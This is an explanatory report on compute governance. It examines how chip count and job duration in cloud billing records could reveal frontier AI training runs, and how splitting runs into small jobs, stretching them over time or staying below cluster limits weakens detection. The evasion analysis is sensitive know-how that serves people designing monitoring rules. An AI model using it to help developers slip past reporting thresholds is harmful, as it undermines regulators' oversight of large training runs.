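# Chip count and job duration as signs of large AI training runs, and how splitting a run into small jobs weakens them

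## Chips, jobs and training runs

Compute monitoring is a proposed way to oversee AI development by measuring the computing power ("compute") that developers use. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Companies that rent out these chips already know how many each customer uses and for how long, because they charge on that basis. Some policy proposals would use those two figures as a readily available sign of a large training run. Developers can make the figures less reliable by splitting a run into smaller jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the term "compute structuring" for splitting or altering computing work to avoid a rule, by analogy with bank customers who break up a large transaction so that no single part triggers a report.

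A compute provider (a company that rents out AI chips in its data centres) can tell from its billing records what type of chip a customer used, how many and for how long, but not for what purpose. If a customer has held several thousand chips for two months without a break, these records alone would not show a regulator whether the customer was training a frontier model. The customer could have used the chips to train one very large model or dozens of small ones, to answer the public's questions with an existing model, or to simulate the climate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes compute accounting, which estimates how much computing a customer or job has used, from workload classification, which determines what kind of work it was. Chip count and duration are direct evidence of the amount of computing but only indirect evidence of the kind of work.

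### From chip to job

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the familiar types. A node is a single computer, which may hold several accelerators. A cluster is a group of nodes with links fast enough for them to work on one task together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of GPU clusters, counts an installation as one cluster only if it stands on one continuous campus, has a high-bandwidth network throughout and forms one system. Two halls in different cities are therefore two clusters, even if one customer rents space in both.

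Meta described such a cluster in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper on the Llama 3 language models. Each server holds eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and each rack holds two servers. A pod of 192 racks has 3,072 chips, and eight pods in one building make a cluster of about 24,000 chips. The network has less capacity per chip between pods than within them, so Meta's software is designed to keep the heaviest traffic inside a pod.

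Users of a cluster seldom pick out chips by hand. They send a request to a scheduler, the software that queues requests and assigns nodes to each one. A job is one such piece of work, with a set of chips, a start and an end. In a benchmarking recipe that NVIDIA publishes for training Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's family, the command that submits the job to the scheduler names the number of nodes and the account to charge. A record of chips and hours is thus a by-product of ordinary bookkeeping. (A provider that rents out whole nodes may see only the rental, in units that run from seconds to months, while the customer runs a scheduler of its own on top.)

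A training run is all the computation that produces one trained model, however many jobs that takes. A scheduler's log may not show which jobs belong to the same run.

AI jobs come in several kinds. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, so that the model follows instructions or gains a particular skill. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training shifts the model towards the answers that scored well. Inference means using a model to produce output without changing the model.

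Meta planned to pre-train Llama 3 over 1.2 million update steps, far more than the 8,500 to 9,000 it used to fine-tune its largest models. Training can also involve inference. Before fine-tuning, Meta had the latest version of the model write between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best for training.

### Why the chips work in step

Training runs use so many chips partly because of memory. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also has to store a lot of other data, and the smallest arrangement in NVIDIA's recipe that holds the whole model has 576 chips.

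The other reason for using many chips is time. On NVIDIA's figures, 576 chips need 98 days to train this model on a trillion tokens, 1,152 chips need 49 and 2,304 need 25. Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which would have taken 576 chips more than four years. A developer who wants the model while it is still worth having must use more chips. Seferis and Fist put the typical length of a frontier run at about 100 days.

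Spreading one model over thousands of chips means cutting up the work, and in the main stage of pre-training Meta made three kinds of cut at once:

- Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a single layer of the model. Meta spread each layer over eight chips, which have to trade partial results constantly and therefore sit in the same server.
- Pipeline parallelism deals out the layers in order, as on an assembly line. Meta used 16 stages, so that 8 × 16 = 128 chips together carried text through the whole model.
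- Data parallelism sets many such groups to work on different text at the same time. Meta ran 128 groups of 128 chips, which gives 16,384.

After each step, the groups pool their gradients (the corrections each group computed from its share of the text) and all continue with the same updated parameters. One step covered about 16 million tokens and, by the arithmetic below, took about six seconds. Data parallelism tolerates slow links best of the three, so research on training across distant sites with little communication builds on it.

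A training run is easily disrupted because its chips work in lockstep. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 job interruptions in a 54-day period of pre-training. Of these, 419 were unplanned, most of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A single chip failure could force the whole job to restart, and one slow chip could hold up thousands of others. When all the chips paused or resumed together, the data centre's power draw changed abruptly by tens of megawatts.

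After an interruption, training can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Meta's software saved the state held on every chip, between one megabyte and four gigabytes per chip, and the more often it did so, the less work a breakdown destroyed. Even with more than eight interruptions a day, useful training filled over 90% of the elapsed time. A checkpoint works just as well after a deliberate stop, and in principle training can resume from it on different machines. Training therefore never technically required an unbroken two-month job, and a monitoring scheme that looks for one depends on developers running such jobs out of convenience and habit.

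### Two ways of counting the same computation

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers. Throughput is the rate, in FLOP per second. Anyone who knows the model and the data can estimate the total from them:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, explains where the six comes from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find the corrections takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any given token, so only the active parameters are counted. If the developer goes through the same text several times, each pass counts.

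Anyone who knows the hardware can approach the total from the other side:

compute supplied = chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time

Peak throughput is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's maximum rate of computation. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a job achieves. It falls below 100% partly because chips spend time waiting for memory or the network. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the usual range for large distributed runs.

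Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good test because Meta published the terms of both formulas. From the model and the data:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is the figure that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives. On the hardware side the paper reports 16,384 H100 chips at 41% utilisation for the main stage, and NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used:

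16,384 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.41 ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days. The calendar time must have been somewhat longer, since interruptions took up to a tenth of it and the paper also lists a configuration with only 8,192 chips. The run almost exactly matches the opening case of one user running thousands of chips for about two months.

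Neither formula is exact. NVIDIA's recipe counts operations layer by layer, including those that grow with the length of the text, and gives about 9% more operations per token than the rule of six. That difference hardly matters when legal thresholds are set at round powers of ten. The number format matters more. In FP8, an 8-bit format, the same H100 has twice the peak, 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP per second, so a provider needs to know which format the customer chose to use the right peak. The actual gain is smaller. On 576 chips, NVIDIA measured a speed-up of about 59%, because utilisation fell from 55% to 44%.

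The developer knows the model's parameters and training tokens and can use the formula based on them, but the provider knows only the chips and hours rented and needs the other formula. If a customer rents 16,384 H100s for 60 days, the provider can calculate that the chips performed at most 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16, and between 2.5 and 4.2 × 10²⁵ at ordinary utilisation. Heim and colleagues treat such a total as an upper bound on any single piece of work inside it, and the customer may have used it all on one model or divided it among many. Even if it all went to one model, the total doesn't determine the model's size, since half the parameters and twice the tokens give the same product.

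No such figures are public for the closed frontier models of 2026, so Llama 3.1 405B serves here as a documented historical case, not as a measure of current practice. Outsiders can only estimate the figures, and their estimates are poor when their inputs are poor. Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. It classes such estimates as "speculative", with a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction. Even utilisation is seldom recorded publicly, and Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models when it analysed the causes of growth in training compute. A provider can use its own billing records to estimate how much computation its chips have done to within a factor of about two, while an outside analyst's range may span a factor of nearly a thousand.

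### Who would watch, and why from outside

The compute provider is the nearest observer of a training run. Heim and colleagues want it to act as an intermediary between developers and the state, much as banks do under money-laundering law. It would keep records, verify who its customers are and what they claim to be doing, and in some cases cut off access. Several leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with companies that do. Heim and colleagues count these in-house operations as providers too, so that a developer could not escape the rules by calling its computing internal.

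A regulator has a less direct view and depends on what others report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that thresholds and reporting duties based on the amount of training compute are unenforceable if nobody can see the compute. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) adds that many proposed regulations assume somebody can tell training from other work.

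A treaty verifier, who checks for one state that another is keeping an agreement, is in the hardest position. The cluster's operator may be the party under suspicion, so its records are only as trustworthy as the operator itself. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) address this case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* by looking for signs of training in the electricity a facility draws, which a meter can measure even if the operator is dishonest.

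None of the three could easily read the customer's code and data, though doing so would answer the question most directly. Model code and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and some providers build competing models themselves. According to Heim and colleagues, providers audit their own employees' access to customer data and do not open it without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. A state would presumably guard a military or national project even more closely. A verifier who did receive some code would then have to establish that the chips had run it. Some newer chips have a protected mode that might one day let a customer prove chosen facts about a job while hiding everything else, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that nobody had yet fully validated the technique in production.

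Billing data avoids most of these difficulties. Providers already collect it, it reveals little about what the customer is working on, and Heim and colleagues rate it as very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. The number of chips and the hours of use are the most trustworthy facts a provider has about a customer's work, but they are also among the least specific. More detailed readings, such as network traffic between nodes or how busy each chip is, reveal more about the kind of work, but a customer can distort them by changing how the job runs, which would probably slow it down.

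## What chip count and duration reveal about a job

The case for treating chip count and duration as signs of frontier training is an argument in four steps:

1. A frontier run takes a predictable amount of compute, at least to the nearest power of ten.
2. The developer has to finish it within months.
3. The run therefore occupies thousands of chips at the same time.
4. Few other customers hold so many chips for so long.

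If all four steps hold, a provider can identify likely frontier runs from its invoices without inspecting the customer's code or data. The steps about compute, deadlines and chips are mostly arithmetic, and they hold fairly well as long as developers keep working as they do now. The step about other customers is empirical, and the published evidence for it is weaker than it first appears.

### How much compute, and how soon

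Some AI rules already build in the expectation about compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, lists the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls between the two. A provider that only has to check compliance with such a rule can take the expectation as given, because it doesn't have to find runs below the threshold.

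The expectation is a weaker guide to what a model can do. Ansari argues that developers now gain much of a model's capability after training, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might then take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute to answer, though these figures are illustrative and nobody has measured them. Heim and colleagues stress instead that each new generation of models usually takes about ten times the training compute of the last. Both could be true if the leading developers use more training compute each year while others reach an older level of capability with less. A search for very large runs would then find the leaders and miss some of the followers.

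Seferis and Fist's typical 100 days is a commercial deadline that reflects how long a developer will wait for a model, and developers of much smaller models wait about as long. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a cluster of 800 H100s that the Japanese hosting company SAKURA internet built for AI development. Its designers wanted it to continue the pre-training of a 70-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens within four months. Their reference was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that occupied 384 A100s (an older NVIDIA chip) for three and a half months. By the rule of six, the training SAKURA internet planned for would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta's Llama run used about 300 times as much compute and finished in two to three months. Duration alone therefore reveals very little about the size of a run, since developers tend to get enough chips to finish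 within a few months, whatever they are training.

A developer without competitors could spread a run over a year instead of three months. This would cut the number of chips it needs at any moment to a quarter, while the total chip-hours would stay about the same, so the rental bill need not rise much. The main drawback is delay, which a company in a race would be unlikely to accept but a patient state programme might. Chip count doesn't help detect a run stretched out this way unless the provider also keeps a running total of chip-hours.

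### From an amount of compute to a number of chips

The number of chips follows from the hardware formula turned round:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak throughput × utilisation × time)

Heim and colleagues give an example for the former US threshold. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a customer would need around 60,000 H100s at a utilisation of 34%. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, and NVIDIA's 16-bit peak for the H100 is 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second, so the formula gives:

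10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 38,000 chips

Heim and colleagues' published figure of 60,000 chips is more than 50% higher than the H100's 16-bit peak implies. Their example does not state a peak, and working backwards from 60,000 chips gives about 630 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip, which matches neither the 16-bit nor the 8-bit peak of the H100. At the 16-bit peak, 60,000 chips would finish the job in 57 days, or would take the full 90 days if utilisation were only 22%.

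The discrepancy doesn't affect their policy argument, which would hold for any number in the tens of thousands. But it shows how much such an estimate can vary even when nobody is trying to mislead. Utilisation ordinarily ranges from 30% to 50%, and the run would need 43,000 chips at the low end and 26,000 at the high end. If the developer trains in FP8 and achieves the 44% utilisation that NVIDIA measured on a small cluster, about 15,000 chips are enough. A provider that set its alarm at 60,000 H100s would miss all of these runs. To catch them, it would have to set the alarm near the low end of the range and accept that some of the customers it flags could not have reached the threshold in practice.

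With the 16-bit peak and 34% utilisation, the requirement for different amounts of compute is roughly:

| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | H100s needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 380 | 94 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,800 | 940 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,000 | 9,400 |

Documented training jobs fall at the upper end of this range. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) mentions a 100,000-GPU cluster at xAI and a 175-billion-parameter model that ByteDance trained on 12,288 GPUs. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) reports a ByteDance job that trained a mixture-of-experts language model on 11,520 GPUs. These are public figures from past work, and closed developers may well use more GPUs.

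A chip count is also hard to interpret without the type of chip. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes pre-training on a cluster of 504 B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, of which 480 trained the model and 24 were spares. Each B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, so 240 B200s have as much memory as the 576 H100s in the smallest setup in NVIDIA's recipe for Llama 3.1 405B. A limit set in chips therefore goes out of date with each hardware generation, and a provider can compare customers more accurately by converting chip counts into operations per second.

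### What the chips could do and what they did

The formula needs a figure for utilisation, which billing records do not contain. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of estimating the compute a customer has used. Theoretical compute is what the rented hardware could have done, which the provider calculates by putting an assumed utilisation into the formula. Empirical compute is estimated from measurements of the hardware as it runs, such as the number of instructions executed (recorded by counters inside the chip), data moving to and from the chip's memory, traffic between nodes, or power draw.

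The two can lie very far apart. Konishi and colleagues ran several standard benchmarks on the H100s of SAKURAONE. In an unofficial run of a test that trains a GPT-3-sized language model, each chip achieved 815 × 10¹² FLOP per second. On Linpack, which solves a large system of equations in high precision and decides the world ranking of supercomputers, each achieved 43 × 10¹². On HPCG, a benchmark built around irregular memory access and constant communication, the figure was about 0.5 × 10¹². Per chip and hour, a provider would send the same invoice for all three, although the training test performed some 1,600 times as many operations as HPCG. (An operation in high precision is also more work for the chip than one in low precision, which is one reason why adding up operations across different kinds of computing is awkward.)

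Theoretical compute can also be too low. Konishi and colleagues reported a utilisation of 41% for their training result, measured against the H100's peak FP8 rate of 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP per second. A provider that assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation would have estimated 396 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip for the same job, less than half the actual rate. A total from billing records is a strict upper bound only if the provider assumes the fastest number format the chip supports and 100% utilisation. With more ordinary assumptions, it is a best guess, and the true total may be higher or lower.

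Measurement narrows the range, but even a perfect count of operations is only an upper bound on the size of any one run. Some measurements are also hard to get. When a customer rents bare machines and installs all the software, the provider cannot easily read the counters inside the chips. The provider can still see power draw, but power draw does not rise in simple proportion to the work done, and interpreting it requires calibration for each type of chip.

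The provider also knows what network the customer ordered with the chips. This is as hard to fake as the number of chips, because the provider has to install or configure the fast links that a large run needs. Heim and colleagues suggest that a request for tens of thousands of accelerators on one high-bandwidth network alone makes it much more likely that the customer is planning large-scale training. The provider also meters data entering and leaving the cluster, sometimes for billing, and these records can help show whether machines elsewhere took part.

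### How rare are large, long jobs?

Several operators have published records of every job on their clusters over a period of months. These records allow at least a partial test of the claim that few jobs are both large and long. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million chip-hours. RSC-1 serves research of all kinds, including language models, and RSC-2 mainly serves computer vision. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which developed language models of 7 to 123 billion parameters on two clusters, Seren and Kalos. Konishi and colleagues followed one project to build a medical language model in Japanese,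 which had exclusive use of the SAKURAONE cluster in early 2025.

| Cluster | Chips | Smaller jobs | Larger jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-1 (Meta) | 16,000 A100s | More than 40% of jobs used one chip | Jobs on 256 or more chips took over 66% of chip time |
| RSC-2 (Meta) | 8,000 A100s | A stronger tilt towards one-chip jobs | Jobs on 256 or more chips took over 52% of chip time |
| Kalos (Shanghai) | 2,416 A100s | Evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of chip time | Jobs on 256 or more chips took over 96% of chip time |
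| Seren (Shanghai) | 2,288 A100s | One-chip jobs took under 2% of chip time | Pre-training made up 0.9% of jobs and 69.5% of chip time |
| SAKURAONE | 800 H100s | 76.9% of jobs used one node and took 1.8% of chip time | Jobs on 17 or more nodes (136 chips) made up 3.3% of jobs and took 73.3% of chip time |

Across clusters, nearly all jobs are small, and a few large ones use most of the chip time. In Meta's clusters, over 90% of jobs used less than one server, while jobs on about 4,000 chips made up less than 1% of the total but used 12% of the resources. As a first filter, a provider could look only at jobs on 256 chips or more, which would leave few jobs to check and still cover most of the compute.

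The traces support the claim about other customers less than they seem to, because they come from clusters for AI research and development. Most large jobs on these clusters are training jobs, so they resemble one another. On a shared commercial cluster the distribution can look quite different. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* compares its own trace with one that Alibaba collected in 2020 from a mixed cluster, where one-chip jobs accounted for over 68% of chip time. Even a "large" job on 256 chips uses only one sixty-fourth as many chips as Meta's main configuration for Llama 3.1 405B, and RSC-1 is the only cluster in the table that could have come close to holding that configuration. The traces show that jobs on hundreds of chips are rare among AI developers, but they cannot show how many customers worldwide hold tens of thousands of chips or what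 those customers use them for.

At the Shanghai laboratory, the median job lasted two minutes and fewer than 5% of jobs ran for more than a day, even though the clusters' main purpose was to train language models. On SAKURAONE, most jobs finished within tens of minutes. A long tail appeared only among the larger jobs, and 13.6% of those on 17 to 32 nodes ran for more than a week. Meta limits jobs on its research clusters to seven days.

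Large jobs are short partly because they fail. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure, compared with 47.7 days for jobs on eight chips, and they projected 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 chips. Developers also stop jobs on purpose. Nearly three quarters of the chip time on SAKURAONE went to jobs that users cancelled, often because they had set a long maximum duration and ended training once the model stopped improving. Li and colleagues report that a ByteDance training job on 4,864 chips went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, or about one every 48 minutes, and that ten of them were for debugging.

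A rule that flagged only single jobs with both many chips and a long duration would therefore miss much frontier training, even if no developer were trying to hide its training. The relevant duration is how long a customer holds the chips, across all restarts. Billing records capture this whether or not the jobs run on those chips are related.

### Who else holds thousands of chips for months

Inference is the most serious alternative explanation for a large holding of chips. A popular AI service needs its chips day and night for as long as it stays popular. Ansari notes that getting more capability out of a deployed model sometimes takes computing comparable to a small training run. A service with many users has to multiply the computing for each answer by the number of users.

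Suppose a company serves a model with 405 billion parameters on 16,384 H100s, as many as Meta used in the main stage of training Llama 3.1 405B. At two operations per parameter, the model needs 810 billion operations to read or produce one token. At 20% utilisation, the chips can process about 4 million tokens per second, or 350 billion a day. Fifty million users would keep the whole fleet busy if each accounted for 7,000 tokens a day, which is a few long conversations. An invoice for two months' use of the chips would look very much like the invoice for training Llama 3.1 405B.

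The published traces don't cover the chips used to serve finished models to the public. The Shanghai laboratory deployed its finished models on a separate cluster and left that cluster out of its data, and the SAKURAONE project consisted of training, fine-tuning and evaluation. Operators have published a good deal about how they build models but much less about the fleets that serve them to the public. The claim that few other customers hold so many chips for so long is therefore untested for these fleets, where it is most doubtful.

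More detailed measurements would help distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues expect training chips to work at a fairly constant rate with little outside traffic, whereas an inference service has a load that varies with demand and must send its answers out of the data center. An inference fleet also doesn't need a fast network connecting all its nodes, because each copy of the model can run on a few machines. Chip count and rental length don't show these differences, although the type of network ordered may give a hint.

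Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because it mixes the two. Heim and colleagues class it with fine-tuning as "enhancement", a stage after pre-training, and expect scale to help tell the stages apart. Scale would help less if developers spent more compute on the later stages. Li and colleagues describe this later work at ByteDance, where several teams try different strategies on the same base model and quickly end jobs that bring no improvement. A provider could see thousands of chips in use for months and correctly conclude that the customer was improving a frontier model, even though no single job came near a threshold.

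Scientific simulations, such as climate models, can occupy many of the same accelerators for a long time, so chip count and duration alone may not distinguish them from AI training. But simulations as large as a frontier run are probably rare. SAKURAONE, a cluster with only 800 H100s, ranked 49th in the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2025, which suggests that few machines on the list have the tens of thousands of modern accelerators that a frontier run requires. This evidence is limited because the list includes only systems that someone chose to submit. Simulations are also fairly easy to recognise once a provider can look at the chips, because AI work usually uses low-precision number formats and most scientific computing does not.

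A customer that holds tens of thousands of linked chips for months is most likely training a frontier model or running a large inference fleet. At a few hundred or a few thousand chips, there are more possibilities, including fine-tuning, research experiments, simulation and training ordinary models.

### When the provider sees only a reservation

A provider that runs the scheduler can at least see separate jobs. When a customer reserves whole machines and runs its own scheduler, the provider may have a record of only the number of nodes reserved and the start and end dates.

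In the SAKURAONE project, one customer had 800 H100s to itself for about three months, which a reservation record would show as 72,000 chip-days. Large jobs on 17 to 32 nodes dominated from mid-January to early March, while the team continued pre-training two existing models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, on various datasets. Medium-sized jobs on 3 to 16 nodes became more frequent from mid-February, probably because the team had moved on to fine-tuning. A week-long job on 32 nodes used 1,792 chip-days, so anyone who treated the whole reservation as one training run would have overstated the size of such a job about forty times.

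The error is not always so large. In Kalos, pre-training took 94% of chip time, so a reservation of that cluster would have been a fair measure of the laboratory's total pre-training, though that total covered a family of models. Customers have good reasons to hold more chips than any one job needs. The Shanghai laboratory set aside most of its chips for pre-training so that those jobs would not have to queue, and let evaluation jobs wait for whatever was left.

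Chip count and duration can help clear a customer even when nothing is known about the jobs inside a reservation. If all 800 of SAKURAONE's chips had run at their full 16-bit peak for four months, they would have performed 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. FP8 at 44% utilisation gives 7.2 × 10²⁴. The theoretical FP8 peak would exceed the threshold, but no training job comes close to that peak, so a regulator could rule out a run above the threshold on this cluster alone. Chip count and duration are most reliable for ruling out a run, because if a reservation was large enough for one, somebody still has to find out what the chips were used for.

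### Why an accurate test can still raise mostly false alarms

Workload classification tries to find that out. The crudest method uses only the chip count and the network. A finer one trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on telemetry (automatic readings from the hardware, such as power draw and memory use). Heim and colleagues cite work on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds such readings for over 3,000 jobs that used AI accelerators. Classifiers trained on it identified which of ten model architectures an AI job used with up to 95% accuracy. Classifiers for other kinds of high-performance computing were similarly accurate, including some that used only power draw.

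This result is encouraging, but recognising an architecture is a different task from distinguishing training from inference, or a frontier run from a lesser one. Heim and colleagues also caution that the researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use, and covered only a few hardware configurations and sizes. None of the jobs came from customers trying to deceive the classifier. Studies from 2026 have tested more directly whether telemetry and power readings can be used to detect training.

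Even if the 95% accuracy carried over, its usefulness would depend on the base rate, the share of examined jobs that are frontier runs. As an invented example, consider 10,000 large jobs, 10 of which belong to different frontier runs, and a test that classifies both frontier and other jobs correctly 95% of the time.

- Of the 10 frontier jobs, the test flags 9 or 10 (on average 9.5).
- Of the 9,990 other jobs, it wrongly flags 5%, or about 500.

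The test flags about 509 jobs, and fewer than 2% of them are frontier runs, so an investigator would work through more than fifty ordinary customers for each real case. A flagged job is far more likely than an unflagged one to be frontier training, but there are so many ordinary jobs that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. To make half of the alarms correct, the test would have to clear 99.9% of the ordinary jobs. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice because of what could happen after an innocent customer is reported to a regulator.

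Filtering jobs by chip count and duration can raise the base rate of frontier training before anyone applies the classifier. If only 100 of the 10,000 jobs belong to customers who held enough chips for long enough to cross the threshold, and all 10 frontier jobs are among them, the same test flags 9 or 10 frontier jobs and only 4 or 5 others. About two in three alarms are then correct. The real gain would probably be smaller, because jobs that pass the filter resemble frontier training in size, and some, such as reinforcement learning, may resemble it in other ways too. The classifier's accuracy on these jobs could well fall below 95%.

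Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the provider first lists the hardware configurations on which a customer could train a frontier model efficiently. Any customer who wants one of them has to pass an identity check and declare what the chips are for. The provider then tests the declaration with an automatic classifier and looks more closely where the result is uncertain. They expect few customers of any one provider to have enough chips, which makes closer inspection feasible.

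All of this depends on a high entry limit. In the invented example, lowering the limit so that 1,000 jobs pass the filter instead of 100 would raise false alarms from about 5 to about 50, while hits would stay at 9 or 10. A provider would have to lower the limit this way to catch runs split into smaller jobs, and most of the added jobs would be ordinary AI development.

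## What counts as one training run

Any limit on computing has to apply to a unit, and the choice of unit can put the same work above the limit or below it. A rule could count any of five:

- A job is a single request to the scheduler.
- A cluster is a piece of equipment, so a limit on clusters normally concerns a rate (operations per second) instead of a total.
- A customer is whoever pays the bill. A count per customer covers everything that customer rents, including work other than training.
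- A training run is all the computation that produces one trained model.
- A model can have several runs behind it, because developers go on improving a model after the first run has finished. A count per model adds those runs together and may include the computing that produced the training data.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 20,000 H100s at one compute provider for 90 days, then trains it with reinforcement learning on 20,000 H100s at a second provider for 70 days. At both sites the scheduler ends every job after a day, and the next job resumes from a checkpoint. Meanwhile the developer rents more chips from the first provider and uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on them to run an older model for the public. If the training chips reach 40% of their 16-bit peak, pre-training takes 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 4.8 × 10²⁵. The table compares these amounts with the limits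 in the former US executive order, which were 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster.

| Unit | What the count covers | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | One day on 20,000 chips | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Below |
| Cluster | Peak rate of 20,000 chips | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | Below |
| Customer, at the first provider | Pre-training and the older model | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Above |
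| Customer, at the second provider | Reinforcement learning | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Below |
| Training run | Pre-training | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Below |
| Model | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Above |

The first provider's total for the customer exceeds the limit only because it includes inference on a different model, which makes up nearly half of the total. The count per training run depends on where one run ends. The table treats the reinforcement learning as a separate run because pre-training had already produced a trained model, but counting both stages as one run would give the model's total. The choice of unit matters less under a lower limit such as the EU's 10²⁵, which every total in the table except the job's would exceed.

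### Honest runs are already many jobs

The job is the worst of the five units because ordinary training breaks up into small jobs even when nobody is trying to split it. The best-documented case is Llama 3, whose training was interrupted 466 times over 54 days, according to Meta's paper. If each interruption ended a job, the period contained 467 jobs with an average length of 2.8 hours. At the run's normal speed, a job of that length performs about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, so reaching 10²⁶ would take about 1,500 of them. All of Llama 3.1 405B's training, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would come to nearly 600 jobs, and a provider that compared each one with a legal threshold would find none that came close.

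More recent public figures are consistent with this but less complete. The ByteDance job that Li and colleagues described in 2025 restarted even more often than Meta's on average, but some of those restarts were for debugging, so the count reflects engineers' working practices as much as machine failures. Comparable counts for the closed frontier models of 2026 do not seem to be public.

Even on hardware that never failed, a 100-day run would need at least 15 jobs under the seven-day job limit that Meta sets on its research clusters. Training also has stages that may need different numbers of chips, and some of the work, such as generating candidate answers for fine-tuning, is inference.

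### What each law counts

The four main legal texts all set thresholds by counting operations per model in some form, not per job. The executive order also had a limit for clusters.

| Rule | Unit and limit | Later fine-tuning | Synthetic data | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, developers | Model, 10²⁶ operations | Not specified | Not specified | The company developing the model |
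| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | Cluster in one data centre, 10²⁰ operations per second | Does not apply | Does not apply | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster |
| US Executive Order 14110, cloud customers | A foreign customer's training run, 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of that size | Not specified | Not specified | The compute provider |
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | Model, 10²⁵ operations | Included | Included unless the data are public | The company that places the model on the EU market |
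| California, SB 53 | Model, 10²⁶ operations | Included | Not mentioned | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Model, 10²⁶ operations | Included | Not mentioned | The developer |

The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) contains three duties. Developers had to report to the government on the training of very large models, who held the finished model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the model performed in safety tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of large clusters had to report their location and computing power. The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose a rule requiring compute providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, including those who came through a foreign reseller. All the numerical thresholds applied only until the Secretary set others. President Trump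 rescinded the order in January 2025, so it is now mainly of interest as a policy design.

The proposed duty on compute providers applied only when a customer passed both the cluster limit and the model limit. A cluster at the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second would have about 101,000 H100s counted at their 16-bit peak, or 51,000 at their 8-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A developer willing to wait 90 days would need only about 32,500 H100s at the same utilisation, and a free-standing cluster of that size is below the limit at either peak. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on one such cluster, without splitting the run, and the provider would have had nothing to report under the provisional limits.

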